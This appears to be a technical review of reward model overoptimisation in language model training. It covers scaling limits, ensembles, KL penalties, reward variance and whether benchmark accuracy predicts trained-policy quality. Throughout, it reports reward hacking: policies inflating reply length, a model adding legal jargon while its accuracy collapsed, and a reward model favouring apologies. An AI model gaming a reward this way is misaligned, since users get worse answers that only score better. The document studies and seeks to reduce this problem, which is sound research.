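In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much a policy can improve with a given amount of preference data. They model the qualities of possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A KL divergence of K limits the gain in quality to σ√(2K), however much data there is. The data set a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the gap between the best of those replies and the average grows as √(log M). The lower limit applies. Under this model, the worthwhile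 KL divergence grows with log M, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 nats more.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data cap with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using best-of-N with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. These results clearly support slow growth, but the first two fits are too close to show which slow curve is right. The fits for the 4-billion-parameter proxy separated the two curves somewhat better. They did not train a policy or use human preferences, and list both as future work.

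Lambert describes a 2022 experiment at Anthropic that split a dataset of human preferences in half and fitted one reward model to each half. Developers trained the policy against the first reward model and used the second only to check the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Both halves came from the same data collection, so the reward models probably shared some errors, which the check would have missed.

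### Reply length as the exploited feature

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a reward gain comes from longer replies. They used PPO to train policies based on Llama-7B on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which has technical answers ranked by Stack Exchange votes; and RLCD, which has artificially generated preferences between assistant replies. They grouped replies by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Replies in a group are about equally long, so a gain within the group can't come from length.

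They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

This is highest when the reply has exactly L tokens. A panel of 12 LLM judges compared the trained policies with the starting policy.

| Dataset | Tokens per reply, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not from length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
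| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything other than longer replies. That estimate is uncertain because replies from before and after training rarely had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%. The share was also higher on Stack, perhaps partly because replies there were already near the length limit before training.

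The win rates for the length-only reward are harder to interpret because LLM judges also favour long replies. But on WebGPT, the length-only policy did almost as well as the standard policy, even though its replies averaged 118 tokens rather than 230. Choosing the longest of eight replies from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked easy ways to add length, such as repetition, and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers. If so, training for length did improve the replies a little. The learned reward models still did poorly, beating a reward based only on length by two points on WebGPT and losing to it by one point on each of the other datasets.

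Singhal and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT preference data so that longer replies won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing only reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62.

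Length is still a problem with newer models and training methods. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, and its average reply on Arena-Hard prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a method that rescales rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper reports that this gain was at least comparable to that of ordinary GRPO, so the extra thousand or so tokens had added little or nothing to the score. An LLM judge produced those scores, so they don't show how much improvement human readers would have noticed.

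Policies also find other features that raise the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO on a proxy reward added citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words per reply. Its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4.

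Much of that decline happened early. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007 nats at step 45. If that figure covered whole replies, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points, so the figure is probably a per-token average, or the drop is partly sampling noise. Comparing KL divergences between experiments requires knowing whether each was measured per token or per reply.

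Training against written criteria for a good reply can still separate the score from quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a reply. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28%, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

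### KL penalties, retraining and ensembles

The KL penalty in the training formula is the standard defence. Gao and colleagues trained with penalties of different sizes and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A larger penalty kept the policy closer to that point, much as stopping training early would. At the same KL divergence, runs with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. The question remains open, because Gao and colleagues caution that their result could be sensitive to training settings.

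The KL penalty has drawbacks. When Singhal and colleagues tripled it on WebGPT, replies shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but the policy won only 45% of comparisons with the standard one. Penalising length directly stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets, and on RLCD the policy won 44% of comparisons. Wen and colleagues found that a very large KL penalty could make training collapse.

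Another defence is the repeated retraining on fresh preferences that many developers already do. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve would imply if a policy covered the same total distance in k equal stages, each with a fresh reward model:

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With the illustrative values from before and d = 2.7, one reward model gives a gold reward of 1.36, two give 2.30 and four give 3.24. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes repeated retraining as slowing overoptimisation with diminishing returns. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption with repeated training.

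An ensemble scores each reply with several reward models and combines the results, for example by averaging. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If four reward models each have 75% accuracy under the noise model, quality and noise have equal variance in each model's score. When their noise is independent, averaging cuts its variance to a quarter and raises the share of a score gain that is real from 50% to 80%. When half of the noise variance is common to all four, the share rises only to 62%, and even an infinite number of such models would raise it only to 67%.

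Reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation, and the title of a paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems. The reward was the average confidence of four language models, from four developers, that a solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the combined reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator, although the reward rose more smoothly with four. These evaluators were prompted language models and one was the policy itself, so an ensemble of trained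 reward models might track accuracy for longer.

Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews versions that need less, such as one shared network with several output layers or with several small sets of added weights. In one comparison it cites, the added weights worked better against reward hacking than the separate output layers. Other researchers average the weights of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model.

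*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* updates the reward model during training with information from the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it processes a reply. The paper's motivation is that these states look different when the policy is exploiting the reward. The comparison it shows covers eight exploiting replies and eight normal ones, which is very little evidence that the difference would hold for new forms of exploitation.

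### When the reward gives the policy too little to learn from

A reward model can also fail without misleading the policy at all. Suppose a policy has three possible replies to a prompt. It writes A, a good answer, and B, a mediocre one, almost half the time each. It writes C, which is gibberish, once in a million attempts. Two reward models score them on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Reply | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
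|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, mediocre | 0.98 | −1.00 |
| C, gibberish | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly. The inaccurate one scores gibberish above a mediocre answer, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. But the policy almost never writes gibberish. It needs to learn to write A instead of B, and reinforcement learning shifts the odds between them at a rate proportional to the difference in their scores. That difference is 0.02 under the accurate model and 2 under the inaccurate one, so with the same settings the policy initially learns a hundred times more slowly from the accurate model.

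Stretching the accurate model's scores to fill the scale would not help, because C is already at the bottom of the scale. If a developer multiplied every score by 100, C would score −100, and a single sample of C could outweigh everything else in that update. GRPO usually divides scores by their spread within each group of sampled replies. In groups without C, this would enlarge the gap between A and B, but it would also enlarge any random error in that gap.

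Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the reward across the current policy's replies to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn replies. In the example, it is about 0.0001 for the accurate model and 1 for the inaccurate one. A reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have near-zero reward variance.

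Their first theorem says that the time a policy needs to raise its average reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. It holds because the size of each training step depends on the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the training signal can't grow quickly later either, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. The true delay can be much longer than the minimum. In the example, the minimum differs by a factor of about 22 between the two reward models, while the actual speeds differ by a factor of 100.

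A second theorem states that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise true quality, and an almost completely inaccurate one with which training raises it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a very high score to one excellent reply and ranks nearly all others wrongly. It works only if the policy already produces that reply often enough for training to sample it. A third theorem states that which of two reward models raises quality faster can depend on the starting policy. If a reward model singles out one reply, a policy that often produces that reply improves quickly, while a policy that almost never produces it gets nearly equal scores for all its replies and improves slowly.

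These proofs simplify real training by assuming exact gradients and very small steps. The second and third also assume a policy with a separately adjustable number for every possible reply. The proofs don't apply to best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated the scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. They normalised all the scores to a common scale.

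| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward. This advantage faded with longer training, because quality under the imperfect models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Chat models trained with accurate reward models also reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

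After one epoch, the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and accuracy did best, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because the contrast between variance and accuracy comes from the squeezed model, which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. The five ordinary reward models ranked in the same order on both measures, so their results can't be used to tell which of the two mattered. The experiment confirms that low variance can cancel the benefit of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often reward models in ordinary use have this fault.

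Another experiment used public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train policies with up to about 3 billion. The reward model that improved true quality the most differed between policies and was not always the most accurate. Malik and colleagues likewise found that a reward model's usefulness in training depends on whether it shares a lineage with the policy.

High reward variance did not guarantee success either. RM-Gemma-2B, which scores only 65.4% on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increase in training reward, but true quality did not increase correspondingly. A developer who watched only the training reward would have picked it as the best of the four reward models.

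## Whether reward model accuracy predicts the trained model's quality

To test whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better chat model, researchers optimise the same policy several times, changing only the reward model, and compare the results. With PPO or DPO, each reward model requires a full training run. Best-of-N needs no training, so researchers can test many more reward models. In experiments so far, accuracy has predicted the quality of best-of-N outputs well, but the quality of trained models much less reliably.

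### When another reward model defines quality

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They optimised the policy against each reward model with best-of-N and with PPO, without a KL penalty. They measured a proxy's accuracy by how often it ranked RewardBench's pairs of replies the same way as the gold model. They then used the gold model to score the optimised policies on the same 2,733 prompts.

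Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with

share of gain kept = (Q_proxy − Q_start) / (Q_gold − Q_start)

where Q_start is the policy's average gold score before optimisation, and Q_proxy and Q_gold are its averages after optimisation against the proxy and against the gold model itself. Suppose the policy starts at 1.0, reaches 3.0 when optimised against the gold model, and reaches 2.5 when optimised against the proxy. It has kept 1.5 of a possible 2.0 points, or 75%. The paper calls this quantity the "normalised drop ratio" and uses it to measure regret, which makes it sound as if lower were better. By the formula, higher is better.

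Reward model accuracy and the share of gain kept had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of cases that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, the case with higher accuracy therefore also kept a larger share of the gain in about 83% of pairs with best-of-N and 73% with PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

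A developer usually wants to pick a single reward model, so Wen and colleagues also checked how highly the most accurate proxy's policy ranked. They scored it as one divided by its rank, so first place counts as 1 and second as 1/2. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine proxies at random would average 0.31, and always picking the second best would score 0.50. Choosing by accuracy was much better than choosing at random, but it often missed the best reward model.

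These 90 pairs contain much less information than 90 separate experiments, because they reuse the same ten reward models and their policies. The ten differ mainly in how much noise their training labels contained. Reward models from different developers also differ in their base models, data and biases, so accuracy may predict the trained model's quality less well for them than it did here.

### When people judge the trained models

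Frick and colleagues used each of nine public reward models to train a chat model, then had people judge the results. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each reward model ranked the 16. The top reply became the "chosen" reply, and one from a random place in the ranking became the "rejected" reply. They used the same random places for every reward model. Frick and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the nine resulting datasets with DPO.

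Over six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes in blind battles among the nine trained models, the untrained model and two other Llama models. The table compares the resulting arena scores with each reward model's accuracy on the earlier arena votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on arena votes | Arena score of trained model | 95% interval |
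|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1 | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *None (untrained model)* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
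| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Four of the trained models have intervals entirely above the untrained model's. The best of them leads it by 38 points, so it should win about 55% of the decisive votes between the two. Another four scored slightly below the untrained model, but their intervals overlap with its interval, so the votes don't establish that training made them better or worse. Two of those four used Nemotron and the Llama-based Skywork model, which both score above 92% on RewardBench.

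Across the nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the arena scores. For the five whose RewardBench scores appear in an earlier table, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, is −0.65. But those five scores lie between 89.4 and 93.1, because Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. The result is a good reason to ignore small differences near the top of that benchmark, but it isn't evidence that a reward model with 70% accuracy would have worked better than one with 90%.

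Accuracy on human preferences predicted the trained model's quality best. The PPE paper's main correlation is 0.77, and the overall accuracies in its table give 0.71. Much of the correlation comes from the two Athene reward models, which have the highest accuracies and produced the two best policies. Among the other seven, it falls to 0.28. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene, but voters didn't know which model they were judging, so this can't have swayed them.

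The experiment also involves little optimization against the reward models. Each one labels a fixed set of replies from the starting policy, and DPO then trains on those labels. The reward model never scores new replies during training, so the policy has little opportunity to shift toward replies that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

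The votes used to measure accuracy, the final votes and most of the training prompts came from Chatbot Arena. A reward model that matches arena users' tastes will do well on the accuracy test, and a chat model trained with it will do well in the final battles. The correlation may be lower for a developer whose users want something else.

### Selecting replies and training the policy give different answers

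Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, they sampled 16 replies to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an instruction-tuned model from Ai2, and kept the reply that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The prompts came from seven existing tests of maths, programming, reasoning, factual recall and instruction following. Most of these tests have checkable answers, though one, AlpacaEval 2, uses an LLM judge. Across the reward models, average RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the selected replies' average scores on these tests.

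That result comes from a favourable setting. Malik and colleagues first generated replies with stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 replies were correct. When nearly every reply is correct, even a poor reward model will usually pick a correct one, and with the stronger models' replies the seven tests didn't correlate with one another. The weaker model got more replies wrong, which made differences between reward models easier to measure. Those differences will probably be smaller for a developer using best-of-N with a strong model on easy prompts.

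In the PPO experiments, the same Tulu model was trained with each of 17 reward models, and its scores on nine tasks were averaged. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1, while a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO on similar data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
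| Same, but poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Based on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The scores of the nine reward models in the first row spanned almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them spanned only 1.2. The highest PPO result, 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5 on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models of different accuracy also produced similar PPO results.

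Of the 17 reward models, those based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest accuracy and did best in best-of-N sampling, but were among the worst for PPO. The one with the highest benchmark score raised the policy's score from 54.1 to only 54.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a difference in lineage between the reward model and the policy. The difference was fairly small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are both post-trained versions of the same base model. Changing the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

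Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour replies from their own base model or its relatives, but they didn't test whether this caused the poor PPO results. Low reward variance on the policy's replies could also explain those results. The evidence that lineage matters comes from only three reward models with one base model and one policy, partly because PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and policy split text into tokens differently, so we don't know how often lineage causes trouble elsewhere.

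The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models are included. Across all 17, RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results have a correlation of 0.72. Removing only the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, cuts it to 0.21. Removing all three poor ones leaves 14 that a developer might reasonably consider, and the correlation becomes −0.72. For best-of-N, the same 14 give a correlation of about 0.65. The −0.72 reflects the study's design as much as the 0.72 does, because Malik and colleagues chose to include several accurate reward models that didn't match the policy.

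They also tried several training settings and reported the best intermediate version of each trained policy. This is a reasonable way to find out what a reward model can achieve, but it hides any decline later in training. Two reward models with equal results in the table could lead to overoptimisation at different speeds.

### Which accuracy test predicts best

If a developer plans to use best-of-N, it helps to measure the reward model's accuracy on the same kind of task. When Wen and colleagues divided RewardBench into categories, accuracy on maths had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, compared with only 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy in the other categories. In an experiment by Malik and colleagues, accuracy on maths was an especially good predictor of best-of-N results on maths and programming, and accuracy on factuality was the best predictor of the average result.

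Matching the task didn't help in the same way with PPO. Accuracy on maths had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO results on maths, compared with 0.31 for accuracy on safety. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO because the same weights have to handle all of them. In best-of-N, each choice affects only one reply.

**Culture.** A general benchmark may omit the quality a developer cares about. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 prompts about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. Each prompt has one suitable reply and three unsuitable ones. The paper compares CARB with M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench.

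One study compared how well two reward model benchmarks, CARB and M-RewardBench, predict results when the reward models are used. It used 20 reward models to choose among 16 replies from several policies (best-of-N), and 17 to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO. The outcome was measured on three multilingual tests of cultural knowledge, one with extractable answers and two on which GPT-4o rated the replies. CARB scores correlated strongly with the best-of-N results, while M-RewardBench scores correlated weakly. After GRPO, CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in outcomes (a correlation of at least 0.77), while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%.

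This is the most encouraging result for using accuracy as a guide to reinforcement learning. The experiment used the same starting policy, number of reward models and KL coefficient as the RewardBench 2 experiment, but a different optimiser, prompts and outcome tests, so it isn't clear why accuracy predicted the outcomes so much better. GPT-4o may have contributed to the correlation. It turned source material into many of CARB's questions, translated prompts and checked the full set of replies, and it was also the judge in two of the three outcome tests. A reward model that shares GPT-4o's preferences could score well on CARB and also train a model that scores well on those two tests. Zhang and colleagues found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as explicit cultural labels, than on the cultural content of the replies.

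Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores on Personalized RewardBench predict how well a policy meets individual users' criteria. They used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. The judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was given each user's criteria.

The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. Two older personalised test sets gave 0.09 each for best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe their benchmark as strongly correlated with downstream performance, and it does look better on NDCG (0.92 and 0.93), which gives more weight to getting the top of the ranking right. But a random order of the six reward models would give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Swapping two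 neighbours in one of the rankings can change the correlation by up to 0.29.

The paper supports the rankings with confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 760 to 1,070 pairs of replies in each subject area. The intervals are about plus or minus 3 points, and some reward models differ by less than that. On lifestyle questions, for example, two Skywork models scored 71.0% and 70.6%. Testing more pairs would distinguish their accuracies better, but the correlation with outcomes would still be based on only six reward models.

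The judge agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were designed to be easy to separate. Policies trained with six different reward models may produce replies that are much closer in quality, so the judge may agree with people less often when comparing them.

Wen and colleagues found that reward model accuracy did not consistently predict the trained model's quality better when the test used replies from the policy being optimised. With replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the policy in their experiment, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO. With RewardBench's original mixture of replies, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.61, respectively.

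The quality of the replies in each pair mattered more. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor reply predicted results best, while for PPO, accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling reply was more predictive. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO moving the policy further towards high-scoring replies, so the reward model's ability to tell those replies apart matters more. A benchmark full of obviously bad replies may therefore be adequate for best-of-N but a poor guide to PPO.

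Increasing the number of replies per prompt from two to five also slightly raised the correlation between accuracy and outcome, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both gains are small given the paper's stated uncertainty of up to about 0.05. When the total number of replies was fixed, more replies per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew.

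However, labels cost money, and ranking five replies takes more comparisons than choosing between two. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators and held the number of comparisons constant. Extra replies still helped for best-of-N, although returns diminished quickly on small budgets. They gave no significant advantage for PPO.

Frick and colleagues found almost no correlation between a reward model's ability to rank whole chat models and the arena scores of the policies trained with it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked PPE's 20 chat models almost perfectly but did poorly on individual pairs of replies, and it produced a policy no better than the untrained model. DPO learns from differences between replies to the same prompt, so the ability to tell which chat model is generally stronger doesn't help.

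Frick and colleagues also judged each reward model by its weakest categories. They put its scores for categories such as coding, maths and easy prompts on a common scale, then used a low score instead of the average. For accuracy, this raised the correlation with the arena scores to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. That explanation fits reinforcement learning better than their own experiment, because DPO gave the policy little chance to find weaknesses. Weak areas could still have produced bad labels for some training prompts.

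### How much a correlation from nine reward models can tell us

The PPE experiment collected 12,190 votes, but its correlation is calculated from only nine trained models. More votes make each model's arena score more precise, but they don't add models to the correlation. The standard error of each score is about 5 points, while the standard deviation of the nine scores is about 17, so noise in the votes accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in the scores. The main uncertainty is whether another nine reward models would show the same pattern.

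A standard approximation for the uncertainty of a correlation r, measured on n reward models, first converts it to

z = ½ × log((1 + r) / (1 − r))

and then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3). With r = 0.8 and n = 9, z is 1.10 and the margin is 0.80. Converting the two ends back gives an interval from 0.29 to 0.96. The true relationship could be weak enough to be nearly useless for choosing a reward model, or close to perfect.

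| Experiment | Reward models | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| CARB, GRPO | 17 | 0.77 or more | 0.47 to 0.91 (for 0.77) |
| PPE, DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Personalized RewardBench, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

Even these intervals are too narrow in some cases, because they assume the reward models are independent samples, but Malik and colleagues trained many of theirs from the same few base models, with different data and settings. The formula also assumes a roughly linear relationship with no extreme points, and the PPO results for RewardBench 2 clearly don't meet that condition.

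Another problem with the PPE interval is that Frick and colleagues compared many measures of reward model quality and then highlighted the best ones. Their main charts cover five measures on five tests with checkable answers and seven measures on seven categories of human votes, for a total of 74 combinations. With nine reward models and no true relationship, a single correlation would be above 0.67 or below −0.67 about 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce three or four such results among 74 on average, and they would tend to come in groups because many of the measures overlap. The advice to use the weakest category came from the same nine models, so it needs testing on new ones.

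A narrow range of reward models has the opposite effect, because it makes a real relationship look weak. Suppose benchmark scores and outcomes have a correlation R across all reward models, and a researcher studies a group whose benchmark scores are only u times as spread out. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in that group will be

u × R / √(1 − R² + u² × R²)

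With R = 0.87 and u = 1/4, this gives a correlation of 0.40. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, the reward model with the higher benchmark score of two gives the better outcome 84% of the time when both are drawn from the full range, but only 63% of the time when both are drawn from the narrow group. A developer choosing among the top few reward models on a leaderboard is choosing within a narrow group, even if the benchmark's published correlation comes from the full range.

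A narrow range can explain a correlation near zero, such as the one among the nine matched reward models in the PPO experiment, but not why the most accurate reward models in that experiment did worse than the others. Some other difference between the reward models, such as lineage, must explain that.

Most of these experiments also measured quality by proxy. The Wen experiment used another reward model's score. Malik and colleagues relied mainly on tests with checkable answers, which barely measure tone or candour. The CARB and Personalized RewardBench experiments used LLM judges. Only Frick and colleagues asked people to compare the trained models, and those people were arena voters, who have the biases described earlier. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final arena scores for style, reward model accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on checkable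 answers remained as predictive as before. This suggests that a shared taste for certain styles accounted for a small part of the original correlation.

Four of the five research teams were validating benchmarks they had built themselves. They chose the policies, the outcome tests and the rival benchmarks, and each concluded that its own benchmark was useful. Malik and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing PPO results that count against simply picking the highest-scoring reward model on their benchmark. They also found the same pattern on other benchmarks. On the original RewardBench, for example, the three Llama-based reward models scored 88.6% to 89.3%, higher than any of the nine that worked well with PPO.

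### Using accuracy to rule reward models out

Accuracy is most useful for finding reward models that are too poor to use. In the RewardBench 2 experiment, training with a reward model that scored 6.1, well below the 25% expected from guessing, reduced the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0. One that scored about 22 left the average almost unchanged at 54.2, and one that scored about 41 raised it to 56.4. All nine matched reward models with scores of 49.8 or more raised it to at least 59.5. A developer with the same setup could have rejected the first three without running PPO.

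Those figures suggest that once a matched reward model is reasonably accurate, gaining a few more points on the benchmark may help less than matching it better to the policy or the training prompts. The scores at which results levelled off come from one policy and one set of tasks, so they don't set a general threshold.

The case for accuracy is much stronger for best-of-N. The reward model only has to choose among replies that the policy already writes, which is close to what an accuracy test measures. The RewardBench 2 experiment, which has the largest sample of these studies at 113 reward models, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues both support using accuracy to choose a reward model for ordinary best-of-N. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than PPO results. Very large values of N can still cause overoptimisation.

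For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. A developer would reuse its training data and settings, but start from a model in the same lineage as the policy. In their experiment, they trained two reward models on the combined Tulu and Skywork preference data. The one that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72.6, and the policy trained with it scored 54.5 after PPO. The one that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored lower, at 68.0, but the policy trained with it scored 60.4.

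## Whether other training signals close the gap

A developer who doesn't trust an ordinary reward model has other options. DPO needs no separate reward model. Generative reward models write out reasons before choosing a reply, rubrics split quality into a list of criteria, and verifiable rewards come from a program that checks the answer. Lambert and Calandra traced the mismatch to the links between reward model and policy, reward model and evaluation, and policy and evaluation, and none of these options fixes all three.

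### DPO and the reward implied by a policy

Under the usual training formula, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β). DPO uses this relation in reverse. If a policy writes a reply more often than the starting policy did, it is behaving as if that reply had a high reward:

implied reward = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a prompt. In the Linux example with β = 1, training raised the helpful reply from 50% to 73% and cut the refusal from 50% to 27%. The implied rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, which differ by 1, just as the original scores of 1.5 and 0.5 do.

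DPO puts the implied rewards into the ordinary reward model loss and adjusts the policy until chosen replies score above rejected ones. The same network then serves as policy and reward model, so there is no frozen reward model for the policy to exploit. But the preference data still come from the same annotators and can reflect the eventual users' preferences just as badly. Lambert and Calandra add that merging the two models makes each harder to study separately.

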